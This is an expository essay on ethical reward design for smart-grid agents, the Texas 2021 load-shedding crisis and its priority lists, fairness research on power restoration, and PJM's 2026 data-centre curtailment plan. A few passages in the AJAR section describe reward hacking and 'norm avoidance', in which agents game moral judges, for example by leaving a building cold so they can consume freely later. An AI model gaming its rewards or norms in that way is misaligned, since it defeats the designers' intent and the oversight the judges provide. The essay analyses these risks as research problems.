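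In the last two rows, the reward changes during the run to represent a society whose moral priorities change. In the harder case, the reward covered only over-consumption for the first 2,000 steps, or about 83 days if a step is an hour. It then became the average of over-consumption and equity, and after 6,000 steps it also included comfort. The scores cover the whole run, including the months before the first change, so they do not show how fast the agents adapted. The comparison within the medium neighbourhood is more informative. QSOM scored 0.80 and DDPG 0.78 when the reward covered only over-consumption, but 0.83 and 0.71 when the reward changed twice.

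MADDPG came last in every scenario even though it had access to everyone's data. Pooling private data brought no benefit here, which is encouraging for privacy, but other methods might still benefit from it.

### A judge for each value

Few residents could understand the formulas behind these rewards, let alone object to them. In the chapter *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*, Chaput replaced the formulas with four programs called judging agents, one for each moral value. After every step, each judge scores what each building's agent has just done, and the system combines the four scores into one reward. The learning agents receive this reward but not the rules behind it.

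Chaput and two interns built two kinds of judge. The first, LAJIMA, uses logical rules. One rule in the sustainability judge, for example, approves of buying up to 100 watts from the national grid and disapproves of buying more. The judge labels each of the agent's six quantities moral, immoral or neutral, and its mark is

moral labels ÷ (moral labels + immoral labels),

or one half if every label is neutral. An action with two moral labels, one immoral and three neutral therefore gets two thirds. The reward is the average of the four judges' marks.

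A fixed limit like the one in the sustainability rule can hinder learning. An agent that cuts its purchases from 300 watts to 120 has improved, but it is still labeled "immoral", so the reward gives it no incentive to cut further.

The other kind of judge, AJAR, uses a map of arguments that can defeat one another. For example, the argument "this building did not consume too much" is attacked by "it consumed more than the average". But if the building had been short of power for several hours, a third argument defeats the second and reinstates the first. The judge discards arguments that are false in the present situation, works out which of the rest survive, and then compares the number of surviving arguments for and against the action.

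This structure makes exceptions easy to add, which helps against reward hacking, where a program earns high rewards through behaviour its designers never wanted. Chaput imagines an agent that hoards energy in one hour to earn rewards for giving it away in the next. AJAR lets the designer see which arguments applied in each hour, whereas a formula would show only rewards going up and down. The designer can then add an argument that cancels the reward for giving whenever the agent has just been hoarding.

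A resident could probably follow such a map more easily than a formula or a list of logical rules, but Chaput did not test this with anyone. AJAR also requires more data about people than LAJIMA, because its judges can compare each building with all the others. LAJIMA's judges use only what the agent being judged could observe and what it did.

In Moor's classification, the judges are closer to explicit ethical agents than the learners are, because they contain readable moral rules. The judges in AJAR can also show why a building got a low mark. A learner whose only feedback has been a single number develops patterns of behavior without any record of the reasons for them.

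### Changing the panel of judges

Separate judges also make it easy to change the moral rules during a run. In one experiment, the affordability judge began alone, and the judges for sustainability, inclusiveness and security of supply joined in that order, one every 2,000 steps. In another, all four began together and left one by one until only affordability remained. In the journal version of the work on logical judges, Chaput, Duval and colleagues report that the learners complied with the judges' rules even when those rules changed.

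With LAJIMA, agents that learned from the affordability judge alone or the security-of-supply judge alone scored close to 1, but those that learned from the inclusiveness judge alone reached only about 0.5. With AJAR, scores were above 0.9 in every experiment. These higher scores don't show that AJAR's agents behaved better, because each set of judges used its own standards. Scores within AJAR also depend on how arguments are counted. If two of four possible arguments support an action and none opposes it, one method Chaput tried gives full marks because there is no opposition, while another gives 0.75 because two supporting arguments are missing.

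The scores are also averages over all the buildings, so a neighbourhood of 26 could still score 0.92 if two of its agents scored zero.

### What one average hides

The same thing happens inside each reward. Consider four possible actions with invented marks from the four judges:

| Action | Supply | Affordability | Inclusiveness | Sustainability | Average | Lowest mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
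| A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.7 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.2 |

Action A does fairly well by every value, while action B ignores the neighbours completely. Both average 0.70, so an agent that receives the average has no reason to prefer A and may pick between them at random. No one could discover the neglect afterwards by inspecting the agent's table, because it contains only the combined estimates.

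A weighted sum always allows such trade-offs, as the case of the three feeders showed. In that case, a board could still look at the hospital's load and the homes' load separately. Here, the separate numbers are combined before the agent starts to learn, so it learns only from their sum.

Changing the weights does not fix this, because under any set of weights some action that neglects one value gets the same total as a balanced one. If inclusiveness counts double, for example, A still scores 0.70 and B drops to 0.56, but an action with full marks on the other three values and none for inclusiveness scores 0.60, the same as an action with 0.6 on all four.

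Chaput also tried using the lowest of the four marks as the reward. An agent then cannot make up for neglecting one value by excelling at another, and B gets zero. But C and D get the same reward, although C is far better. And if a badly written judge never gives more than 0.2, the reward never exceeds 0.2 whatever the agent does, so the agent learns almost nothing about the other values.

Chaput had the system pick one judge's mark at random and send it to the agent as the reward. The chance of picking a mark is proportional to 1 minus the mark, so with marks of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the system sends the lowest one 75% of the time. The agent's rewards therefore mostly reflect its worst failing and occasionally the rest. This keeps the agent from getting stuck, but it still cannot tell which value a given reward refers to.

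### How the agent recognises a dilemma

The chapter *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences* fixes this by no longer combining the marks. Each cell of the agent's table holds four estimates, one for each value, and the agent consults its owner when no action does well enough on all four.

Before that can work, the agent needs to judge its options fairly, so five versions of it explore the neighbourhood in a training phase. One gives all four values equal weight, and each of the others puts 90% of the weight on a single value, so that together they find actions a balanced search would miss. Each version always tries the action it has tried least, because otherwise an action might look excellent only because of one lucky result.

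The raw estimates grow with training time, so an owner cannot interpret an estimate of 6 on its own. Chaput therefore divides each estimate by the one the action would have if it had received perfect marks every time. The result, qᵢ(a) for action a and value i, is a percentage of the best possible estimate. The owner sets a threshold tᵢ for each value, such as 80% for comfort and 60% for sustainability.

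The agent then discards every action for which another is at least as good on all values and better on at least one. The remaining actions form the Pareto front. A situation is a dilemma if none of these actions reaches all the owner's thresholds, that is, if every remaining action a has qᵢ(a) < tᵢ for at least one value i.

Chaput first tried a simpler definition, which counted any situation with more than one action in the set as a dilemma. In early experiments, this made every situation a dilemma. An action that scores 90% on all four values does not beat one that scores 90.0001% on the first value and 0% on the others, although any sensible owner would readily choose the action with 90% on all four.

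An invented case with two values shows the final definition at work. The owner's thresholds are 70% for comfort and 60% for sustainability.

| Action | Comfort | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|
| Buy enough from the national grid to heat every room | 90% | 40% |
| Buy a little and heat most rooms | 65% | 55% |
| Buy nothing and turn the heating down | 60% | 80% |

None of these actions is better than another on both values, and none reaches both thresholds, so the agent faces a dilemma and asks the owner. If the owner had set the comfort threshold at 60%, turning the heating down would have been acceptable, and the agent would have done it without asking. The thresholds therefore express what the owner wants and also set how much the owner delegates to the agent.

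Once training is over, the agent repeats these steps every hour:

1. It collects the actions that the five versions suggest for the current situation and keeps those on the Pareto front.
2. If any of them reaches all the thresholds, it takes the one with the highest total.
3. If none does, it looks for a saved context that fits the situation. A context is a set of lower and upper limits on all eleven observations, such as "between 18:00 and 23:00, with the battery at least half full".
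4. If a context fits, it takes the action that the owner chose for that context.
5. If none fits, it removes actions that differ by less than 3% in all six quantities and shows the owner the rest. The owner picks one and sets the limits within which the agent should make the same choice again.

A plain sum returns in step 2, but it can do less damage there, because no value can fall below the owner's threshold.

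People find it easier to choose between actions than to assign weights to values. Most can say whether they would rather turn the heating down tonight, but hardly anyone knows whether comfort should count 1.3 times as much as sustainability. Their choices can also depend on circumstances. Chaput describes an imaginary "flexible ecologist", who picks the greenest action as long as comfort stays above a certain level, and an "activist ecologist", who first requires a minimum level of sustainability and then seeks comfort among the actions that meet it. Both could express these preferences by answering questions, without writing a formula.

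### Forty-two questions

The thesis reports one trial of this procedure, with Chaput as the only user. Over 10,000 steps, the agent asked 42 questions, most of them in the first 50 steps. Removing similar actions reduced the number of options from between 8 and 25 to between 2 and 6. An earlier attempt to group similar dilemmas automatically had produced 1,826 contexts, too many to ask a user about.

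All 10,000 situations were dilemmas because Chaput had set the thresholds higher than any action could reach. Lower thresholds would have led to fewer questions, so the number of questions is a worst case. Chaput argues that it is safer to set thresholds too high, which causes unnecessary questions, than too low, which lets the agent settle matters the owner would have wanted to decide.

The figure of 42 questions is not very impressive, because the number depends on how widely the owner sets the limits. One of Chaput's first contexts covered about 800 later dilemmas. An owner could avoid all further questions by setting the widest possible limits the first time, but the agent would then do the same thing in every dilemma. It would be better to show the owner a sample of the other 9,958 decisions and count how many the owner agreed with.

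Each answer also requires the owner to set 22 limits for the eleven observations, or 924 over the whole trial. Some of these limits concern quantities that few people have a feel for, such as the equity index. Chaput acknowledges that the interface would confuse ordinary users. The Landau households, two of which never changed a bid in thirteen months, would probably not have tolerated it. An agent also cannot wait for its owner to answer at three in the morning. Chaput suggests that it could act on a default and present a list of unsettled dilemmas later, which seems much more practical.

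A harder problem is that the owner also controls values that protect other people. Comfort and cost are largely the owner's business, but inclusiveness concerns the neighbours. If an owner sets the inclusiveness threshold to zero, the agent ignores the neighbours whenever this suits the household. Chaput asks whether users should be able to switch off such a value, but leaves the question open. It would be reasonable to let owners raise the thresholds for inclusiveness and sustainability but not lower them below a minimum agreed by the neighbourhood. Setting that minimum means combining many people's values, a separate problem that the Dutch citizen consultation took on.

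The procedure also gives up QSOM's ability to adapt when the neighbourhood or the judges' rules change. The agent can compare its actions fairly only if they stay the same, so Chaput freezes them after training, and the agent cannot adapt until someone retrains it. No version in the thesis keeps the values separate, consults the agent's owner and continues learning all at once.

### From the simulator to a street

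The experiments show that agents can learn to score well with moral judges, but not that anyone would approve of the behaviour that earned those scores. Chaput acknowledges this limit in *Synthesis, discussion, and perspectives*, describing the system as a proof of concept that is not yet suitable for the real world. Chaput also suggests field experiments in which people compare descriptions of what a human and a machine did and say which behaved less morally. Scheirlinck and colleagues add that the simulator is simpler than other grid simulators and that agents trained in it could not run a real grid.

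The choice of values has the same weakness. Chaput writes that the researchers acted as "almighty" designers, and that a real system would need a discussion among users, philosophers and others affected. That discussion would have to cover the rules as well as the names of the values. Most residents would accept "environmental sustainability" as an aim, but some would object if they learned that its rules count selling solar power against them.

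The thesis is unusually open about such choices for its field. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed several dozen papers and found that most do not explicitly state which ethical view they implement. Research teams rarely use the same test setting, and they mostly compare their programs with ones that were not designed to be ethical. The reviewers found only two moderately sophisticated simulations in the literature, one of which is a smart grid.

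Their criticism about comparisons also applies, in a slightly different form, to Chaput's work. DDPG and MADDPG learned from the same moral rewards as QSOM, so the experiments compared learning methods rather than ideas of what is right. Comparing those ideas would be more interesting, and the open-source simulator makes it possible. The project's documentation, by EthicsAI, explains how to write new argument-based judges. For example, a researcher could replace the equity judge with one that scores only the comfort of the least comfortable building, then see whether levelling down disappears and how the other buildings are affected.

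Later work from Lyon suggests that keeping the values separate does not fully solve the problem of averages. Suppose an action brings full comfort and no sustainability on half of all days, and the reverse on the others. Chaput's table would record about 50% for each. An owner with thresholds of 40% would never be alerted to a dilemma, even though one of the two values gets nothing every day. *Thesis of Timon Deschamps*, a summary of doctoral research that Chaput co-supervised, deals with preferences under which every outcome matters and a good one cannot make up for a bad one. Earlier methods either gave unstable results or needed data storage that grows exponentially with the number of values. Deschamps found that a more compact form, which grows only with the square of that number, often does as well or better. Deschamps also uses a smart-grid simulator to illustrate how hard it is to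 evaluate whether an agent is ethically aligned.

Benoît Alcaraz, who worked on AJAR as an intern, has since addressed the labour of writing moral rules by hand. His *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) presents an algorithm that extracts from data the reasons why a rule may not apply in a given case. This would help with a real grid, where there are many exceptions and nobody knows them all.

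But agents can also exploit exceptions. Alcaraz describes "norm avoidance", a relative of reward hacking in which an agent learns to game the norms it is supposed to follow. This could happen in AJAR's own example. If a judge excuses heavy consumption by any building that has been short of power for several hours, an agent might learn to leave its building cold all afternoon so that it can consume freely in the evening without losing marks. A designer could prevent this by adding one more argument, but would first have to notice the problem, which would not show up in the agent's marks.

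## Texas, February 2021: who was on the list of consumers to spare

In February 2021, utilities in Texas had to decide for almost three days who would go without electricity in freezing weather. They relied on a list of critical consumers, such as hospitals and fire stations, whose feeders they tried to leave on. Regulators and utilities had set these priorities without calling them machine ethics, and people, not software, gave most of the orders. But the list served the same purpose as the moral scores in the Bremerhaven and Lyon prototypes, and utilities used it in a real emergency. It left out many of the gas facilities that supplied power stations, so utilities made the shortage worse when they disconnected some of them. It also had no category for people who were in danger simply because they were old and their homes were getting cold.

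### Forty minutes on 15 February

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates the grid for most of the state. The most detailed account of the crisis is *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the report of a joint inquiry by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards.

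Demand reached 69,871 MW on the evening of 14 February, a winter record. Overnight, power stations began to fail faster than ERCOT could respond. Across Texas and the neighbouring regions, frozen equipment caused 44% of the failures that month, and fuel problems, mostly with gas, caused another 31%. For more than two days, Texas was without an average of 34,000 MW of generation, almost half the winter record. The Texas grid has only weak links to its neighbours and could import little more than 1,000 MW.

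ERCOT first called on consumers who had agreed to reduce their demand. When that was not enough, it ordered involuntary load shedding.

| Time of order (a.m.) | Total load ordered off | Grid frequency (normally 60 Hz) |
|---|---|---|
| 1:20 | 1,000 MW | 59.94 |
| 1:45 | 2,000 MW | 59.82 |
| 1:50 | 5,000 MW | 59.50 |
| 1:55 | 8,500 MW | 59.31 |
| 2:00 | 10,500 MW | recovering |

The relays that protect Texas generators start a nine-minute timer when the grid's frequency falls below 59.4 Hz. In February 2021, the frequency stayed below that level for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, about 17,000 MW of generation would have disconnected, which could have blacked out the entire Texas grid. Nobody could have weighed the claims of individual consumers in that time, so who lost power depended on lists that utilities had made beforehand.

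By seven that evening, ERCOT had ordered 20,000 MW of load disconnected. The shedding lasted more than 70 hours and was the largest controlled disconnection in American history. According to FERC and NERC, more than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input–Output Methods* reports that more than four million households lost power, for up to two weeks. The longer period may include time spent repairing ice-damaged lines after ERCOT's orders ended. The same paper cites an estimate of 227 million consumer-hours without power, an average of at most about 57 hours per household.

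### From megawatts to feeders

ERCOT told the local utilities how much load to cut, and the utilities chose which feeders to disconnect. Their choice was limited because ERCOT's rules reserve at least 25% of the load for automatic relays, the last defence if the frequency collapses. Utilities also tried to spare any feeder serving a critical consumer.

At its worst, the order to shed load reached 28% of ERCOT's peak demand. Together with the 25% reserved for automatic shedding by relays, this took up more than half of the load before utilities had exempted any hospitals. Utilities had planned to rotate much smaller outages, and they now had too few feeders left to restore power to one district by cutting off another. Some used feeders that belonged to the automatic scheme, which weakened the grid's protection against a further collapse. ERCOT had also skipped its load-shedding drills that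 winter because of the pandemic.

A place on the list matters much more when outages can't be rotated among feeders. In Texas, a household on an unprotected feeder could lose power for days, rather than the hour or two it would lose in a short emergency.

State rules defined critical loads as those crucial to public safety, including hospitals, police and fire stations, water and wastewater plants, and customers with life-sustaining equipment at home. The rules set out four categories of customer: public safety, industrial, residential with a chronic condition, and residential with a need for critical care. A gas facility could qualify as a critical industrial customer, but it had to notify its utility first. If it did not, neither the utility nor ERCOT had any reason to know that a power station depended on the facility.

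### The gas facilities that nobody had registered

Most of the gas production and processing facilities that FERC and NERC surveyed lacked critical status. When utilities switched off feeders to relieve the grid, they also cut power to some of the equipment that supplied gas to power stations. ERCOT had not foreseen this, because it does not choose the feeders. Yet after a cold spell forced ERCOT to shed load in 2011, federal investigators had recommended that utilities review which gas facilities were critical.

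Such a mistake can make the shortage much worse. Suppose a compressor, which pushes gas along a pipeline, uses 5 MW and keeps a 300 MW power station supplied. If the utility switches off the compressor, the grid sheds 5 MW of demand but loses 300 MW of supply, so somebody has to disconnect another 295 MW of consumers.

FERC and NERC could not say how much gas Texas lost in this way, because ice was also bringing down power lines. Their figures suggest that the missing registrations made the crisis worse but were a secondary cause. Loss of electricity from all causes accounted for 23.5% of the fall in gas production, while freezing and bad weather accounted for 58%. At gas processing plants, the share of losses due to power cuts rose from 15% on 14 February, before the load shedding, to 21% on 17 February, when processing losses were greatest. The missing registrations did not start the crisis,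 since 60% of the gas-fired generating units with fuel problems had them before ERCOT ordered any load shedding.

### Why one score per site is not enough

Adding gas facilities to the list is the obvious remedy, but a list of separate sites cannot fully describe how the sites depend on one another. *Distributed Priority-Based Load Shedding over Time-Varying Communication Networks* (2024) describes a typical program, which gives each load a criticality value between 0 and 1 and sheds the loads with the lowest values first. This is reasonable for a hospital and a shop, since the hospital matters about as much whether or not the shop is open.

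Suppose that either of two compressors can supply the 300 MW power station alone. While both are running, the utility can safely switch off either one, but switching off the other as well would lose 300 MW. No fixed pair of scores can express this. If both scores are high, the utility protects a compressor it doesn't need, and if both are low, it may cut them both. A gas well and the processing plant that cleans its gas, by contrast, need each other, so sparing one is useless unless the other has power too.

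A program could handle such cases by scoring whole plans instead of single sites. For any set S of feeders to switch off, it would calculate

relief(S) = D(S) − G(S),

where D(S) is the consumption that stops and G(S) is the generation that fails as a result. The arithmetic is simple, but someone has to find out which wells, plants and pipelines serve which power stations.

Water systems also depend on electricity. Power cuts and broken pipes lowered the water pressure in Texas, and authorities told more than 14 million people to boil their water. A hospital on a protected feeder still needs clean water, and the pumping station that supplies it may be on an unprotected one. Denton, north of Dallas, lost its gas supply and then had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations, which most people would put near the top of any list of consumers to spare.

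### How people died

The state health department's final count was 246 deaths in 77 counties. Insurance Journal (2022) attributes 161 of them to extreme cold, and 125 of those who died of hypothermia were 60 or older. Another 25 people died when existing illnesses worsened, for example because they could not get dialysis or oxygen. Road accidents killed 22 people, carbon monoxide 19, fires 10, and falls and other injuries 9.

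Load shedding did not cause all of these deaths, since roads would have been icy anyway. But the official count may be much too low. The Texas Tribune (2022) reports that the state relied on mortality forms, death certificates and informal reports that it could verify. This method can easily miss someone whose heart failed in a cold house if the certificate does not mention the storm. In May 2021, when the official count was 151, BuzzFeed estimated that the true number was four or five times as high, or roughly 600 to 750.

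The list's two household categories were for people with medical conditions, but even by the official count, cold killed more than six times as many people as interrupted treatment and other worsening illness did. A healthy 80-year-old with electric heating and thin walls had no claim to protection. Protecting everyone in that position would have been hard, because there were too many of them to spare all their feeders.

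### Did poorer districts lose more?

*Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm* examines Harris County, which includes most of Houston. The study classed 106 of the county's 786 census tracts as badly affected by power cuts because very few people there were active during the crisis.

| Median across census tracts | Badly affected tracts | Whole county |
|---|---|---|
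| Household income | $40,853 | $56,429 |
| Black residents | 20.4% | 12.0% |
| Hispanic residents | 43.6% | 38.0% |

The differences in income and in the share of Black residents were statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The difference for Hispanic residents was significant only at the looser 10% level. The study concludes that the managed outages were socially unequal.

That conclusion goes somewhat further than the data. Low activity is an indirect sign of a power cut, because people also stay indoors when roads are icy or leave to stay with relatives. It also doesn't show whether a utility switched off a feeder or ice brought down a line, and only the first is evidence of how utilities ranked their consumers.

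*Optimized Renewable Energy Planning MDP for Socially-Equitable Electricity Coverage in the US* (2025) summarises a second analysis of the storm, which found moderate inequality between places in both planned and weather-related outages. That analysis also found longer outages in tracts with lower incomes and more Hispanic residents. The two studies agree about income, but the evidence on ethnicity is less consistent because the Houston result was stronger for Black residents than for Hispanic ones.

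The pattern also appears outside Texas. *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (2025) cites research in which the most socially vulnerable American counties had about twice as many outages of an hour or more as the least vulnerable, and about three times as many lasting eight hours or more. Old equipment and slow repairs could produce these differences even if no one ranked consumers, so the figures are weak evidence about load shedding in particular.

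### Living near a hospital

Utilities can produce unequal outages without looking at anyone's income. An invented city has 200 feeders of equal size, half in the west and half in the east. The utility reserves 25 feeders in each half for automatic relays. It also spares 35 feeders in the west and 15 in the east because they serve hospitals, police stations and other critical sites. That leaves 40 western and 60 eastern feeders to share the outages.

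If the grid operator orders a quarter of the load cut, 50 of those 100 feeders must be dark at any time. With perfect rotation, each is dark for 12 hours a day. Across all feeders, the average is 4.8 hours a day without power in the west and 7.2 in the east. A family beside the hospital, on the same feeder, loses no power, while a family across the street on another feeder loses it for 12 hours a day.

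The rule "spare feeders that carry critical sites" is neutral in its wording, but whether it favours richer or poorer people depends on where a city has put its hospitals and public offices. It would favour the east if the hospitals were there. The same applies to the three feeders in the first section, where sparing one hospital also spared 3 MW of homes. Comparing census tracts cannot show whether the rule had this effect in Houston. That would require matching the utility's switching records to a map of its feeders.

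The advantage to the hospital's neighbours is hard to justify morally, since nobody meant to rank them above anyone else. It arises because the switch that protects the hospital controls a whole district. A utility could reduce this advantage by giving the hospital its own line, or by asking the protected households first for other sacrifices, such as voluntary cuts in heating.

### What Texas changed

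In June 2021, Texas passed Senate Bill 3, which made the state responsible for finding critical gas facilities instead of waiting for them to come forward. As FERC and NERC describe it, the law set up a committee to map the state's electricity supply chain, including its gas sources, and to update the map every year. It also told the Public Utility Commission and the Railroad Commission, which despite its name regulates oil and gas, to write rules for designating gas facilities as critical. Utilities must give their customers information about involuntary load shedding. (A law of 2025 deals separately with cutting off data centres.)

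Only facilities that are prepared to operate in a weather emergency can receive critical status. The rule is sensible, because protecting a feeder does no good if the gas well it powers has frozen. It also gives companies a reason to insulate their equipment. But if a company fails to prepare, the households that rely on its gas may suffer too, so the state also inspects facilities and can order improvements.

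The map deals with the main error of 2021, but every addition to the list means longer outages for those not on it. If the invented city protects 20 more feeders for gas equipment, only 80 remain to share the same outage, and each is dark for 15 hours a day instead of 12. That may be worthwhile if the gas keeps a large power station running, but it would not be for a well that supplies very little.

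### Giving vulnerable places more weight

Recent research has tried to put fairness into the calculation itself. Mao, Mehrani and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Power Fairly*, studied the repair of a local grid after a disaster, when crews and electricity are both scarce. Their program chooses which lines to repair first and how much power each place gets in the meantime. In one version, it minimises

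the largest value of vᵢ × hᵢ across all places i,

where vᵢ is a vulnerability score from 1 to 5 and hᵢ is the number of hours' worth of electricity that place i goes without. An hour at half supply counts as half an hour. Only the worst result counts, as with the lowest-mark reward in the Lyon simulator.

Mao and colleagues tested this on a standard model grid with 33 connection points over 24 hours. Their cost figures include an estimate of the economic harm from lost power.

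| Limit on extra cost | Largest v × h | Longest loss allowed where v = 5 | Actual extra cost | Electricity delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 65 | 13 hours | 5.6% | 0.6% less |
| 40% | 60 | 12 hours | 30.4% | 3.4% less |
| 50% | 45 | 9 hours | 49.4% | 5.4% less |
| None | 30 | 6 hours | 76.4% | 8.4% less |

The baseline is the cheapest plan. In the last row, the most vulnerable places lose at most six hours of supply, and places with a score of 3 lose up to ten. The formula gives no protection to a place with a score of 1, because it could lose 30 hours before the loss affected the result, and the test lasts only 24.

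Mao and colleagues therefore added a guarantee. The program first plans a balanced service across places, ignoring vulnerability, and must then give each place at least a fraction β of what it would have received under that plan. With β at 0.75 and no cost limit, the program still kept the largest product at 30. It also gave the worst-served place as much power as any plan could, and the extra cost rose only from 76.4% to 76.5%. When extra cost was limited to 50% or less, though, the guarantee left the largest product at 70, so the program needed a larger budget to both protect every place and favour the vulnerable.

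These results cannot be transferred directly to Texas. The vulnerability scores were random numbers, so the experiment tests the method but provides no evidence about real communities. The program can also supply part of an area's demand, while a Texas utility could mostly just switch a feeder on or off. Some unfairness also has a physical cause that weights can't remove. Under the cheapest plan, one area had no power for 17 hours because it was cut off from any source. Crews had to repair its line earlier to reduce the outage to 10 hours.

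Another experiment limits inequality between groups instead of giving vulnerable consumers extra weight. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) describes a simulated day of load shedding with two groups, one of which has medical or accessibility needs. When losses become too unequal, a fallback takes over from the normal program. The protected group's losses fell from 49.7 to 14.2 MWh, while the other group's rose from 26.8 to 62.3 MWh. The total stayed the same, so the fallback shifted losses from one group to the other, which a single fairness score would hide. The improvement for the protected group would probably be smaller in practice, because the data were synthetic and the original program had a built-in disadvantage for that group.

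*Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* (2024) instead uses the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, to spread cuts more evenly across the grid. With this method, nobody has to decide who is vulnerable, but it treats an equal cut as equally bad for everyone, which is wrong if one district has gas stoves and thick walls and another has neither.

A vulnerability weight can harm the people it is meant to help if a designer puts it in the wrong part of the calculation. Greenough, Murakami and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal SVI-Weighted PSPS Decisions with Decision-Dependent Outage Uncertainty*, studied deliberate shutoffs that prevent power lines from starting wildfires. Their program multiplies the expected fire damage from each line by the social vulnerability of the areas the line crosses, and limits the total risk from all the lines left on. A higher weight raises a line's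 calculated risk, so the program is more likely to switch it off. This protects vulnerable people from fire, but makes them more likely to lose power if the same line supplies them. To protect them from both, a program would also need a weight on the electricity they lose.

### What the software would have to know about a household

Most of these methods score an area, typically with an index that combines census data such as income, age and disability. These indexes are public and easy to use, but they miss an 80-year-old who lives alone in a rich suburb. Feeders also do not follow census tract boundaries, so a utility has to estimate which residents each switch affects.

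To rank households by the harm an outage would do them, a program would need data on how each home is heated, how fast it cools, whether anyone is at home, whether anyone there depends on a medical device, and how long that device's battery lasts. A register can hold some of this, but people have to apply and keep their entries up to date, and those who most need help may be least able to do so. Sensors could supply the rest, but they would intrude considerably on residents' privacy.

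*Fairly Wired* (2025) argues for allocating power cuts household by household, because cuts that look fair between parts of a grid are often unfair between the homes within them. It also criticises earlier household methods that ignored differences in demand and so disconnected people when they needed power most. Considering demand is better than ignoring it, but demand can understate need, as it does in the Lyon simulator, where a family that cannot afford to heat its home seems to need very little power.

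A limit on how long any home can be without power would need far less information, because the utility would only have to record when it switched each home off. It would also address the main cause of death in Texas, the cold, which is uncomfortable after three hours without heat but can kill after three days. It would not help someone whose oxygen machine stops after an hour without power, so utilities would still need a short medical register. Texas utilities could not have kept to such a limit in 2021, because more than half the load was either off or in reserve. They would have needed to switch power off in smaller units, so that they could spare a hospital without also sparing its neighbours and keep rotating outages among the remaining customers.

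## PJM's plan to cut off new data centres first, and its rejection in 2026

In August 2026, PJM proposed that in a power shortage, new data centres that had brought no new generation should reduce their consumption before households, factories and older data centres. Unlike the Texas utilities, which had a list of consumers to spare, PJM wanted to define a class of consumers to cut. On 9 October, FERC rejected most of the plan, mainly because it held that such choices belong to the states. The plan would have given grid software an explicit ranking of consumers, although PJM proposed it as a market rule and did not present it as machine ethics. The dispute was largely about who has the authority to set such a ranking.

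### Why PJM expected a shortage

PJM runs the grid and the wholesale market in the District of Columbia and all or part of 13 states, including Illinois, Ohio and Virginia. In its filing to FERC, PJM (2026) said it hosts the largest concentration of data centres in the world. It expected peak demand to grow by 32,000 MW between 2024 and 2030, and attributed 30,000 MW of that to data centres.

PJM holds capacity auctions, in which it pays power stations to be available in a later year. The auction for the year from June 2027 fell 6,623 MW, or about 5%, short of its target. The next auction fell short by 6,831 MW. Both ended at the maximum price the rules allow, so the price could not rise further to attract more supply.

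PJM sets its capacity target so that a shortage should occur only about once in ten years. Missing the target by 5% raises that risk, especially in extreme heat or cold, but does not mean that the power will go out.

### Who would have gone first

The plan covered any consumer with a peak demand of 50 MW or more at one site, roughly what 25,000 to 50,000 homes use. PJM counted a company's buildings within a mile of one another as a single site, to stop companies from avoiding the rule by splitting a data centre into smaller ones. A consumer was "new" if it started up after 1 June 2027.

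A new consumer could avoid the early cuts by contracting for new generation that would serve the grid for at least ten years, or by receiving a share of the extra capacity that PJM planned to buy in a one-off emergency purchase. Customers of utilities that secure all their capacity outside PJM's auctions were exempt, though these utilities would also have had to find new capacity for new data centres.

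PJM would have cut off new data centres first only in years with too little capacity. After three consecutive years without a shortfall, consumers classed as "new" would have lost that status, and if shortages returned, PJM would have set a new date for deciding who counted as new. A data centre that opened in 2028 might therefore have been among the first to be cut off in 2029 but protected as an existing consumer in 2036.

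### Before or after the paid volunteers

In an emergency, PJM's dispatchers start all available generation, stop non-guaranteed exports, and call on consumers with interruptible service. The dispute was about what the dispatchers should do after taking these steps.

| Step | Existing order | PJM's plan | Proposal from Virginia's regulator and the data centre industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Consumers paid to reduce demand | New large consumers without new generation | Consumers paid to reduce demand |
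| 2 | Non-critical consumers with backup generators | Consumers paid to reduce demand | Designated large consumers |
| 3 | Everyone else, by load shedding | Other non-critical consumers with backup generators | Everyone else, by load shedding |
| 4 | | Everyone else, by load shedding | |

PJM would have cut power to new data centres before consumers who had agreed to reduce their demand in return for payment. The order was also meant to encourage data centres to bring new generation. PJM argued that cutting the paid consumers first would shield the data centres and give them less reason to do so.

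Virginia's State Corporation Commission and the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, had outlined their alternative in June. Both proposals would cut power to large consumers before households, but they differ over milder, more common emergencies. PJM's plan would have affected new data centres whenever reserves threatened to run low, while the alternative would affect large consumers only after voluntary reductions had been exhausted.

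PJM's members voted on eleven proposals on 30 June, but none won two-thirds support. PJM's board then decided to file its own plan. The order of emergency steps was not strict, because PJM's manual lets dispatchers take them in whatever order keeps the system reliable.

### A number from PJM, names from the states

PJM would not have chosen individual data centres. Before each year began, it would have calculated how many megawatts each utility's area might have to give up:

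area's share = N × (new uncovered load in the area ÷ new uncovered load in the whole region),

where "uncovered" means without new generation, and N is either the capacity shortfall or the region's total uncovered load, whichever is smaller. Suppose the region is 3,000 MW short and has 4,000 MW of uncovered load, 1,000 MW of it in one utility's area. That utility's share is 750 MW. If the shortfall were 6,000 MW, the share would be the full 1,000 MW, and PJM would have to find the other 2,000 MW for the region by later steps.

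In an emergency, PJM would have told each utility to reduce demand by up to its share, and the utility would have chosen which consumers to cut under state-approved rules. This division of labour was PJM's main legal defence, because the Federal Power Act leaves the regulation of sales to final consumers to the states. PJM cited a 2004 FERC order under which it determines only the location, quantity and timing of a cut.

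PJM's letter to FERC said that states could decide which consumers to cut, but a clause in the draft rules required utilities to make the reductions "among the Eligible New Large Loads". A state that preferred to cut old steelworks before new data centres would have had trouble complying with that clause.

### What FERC rejected and what it kept

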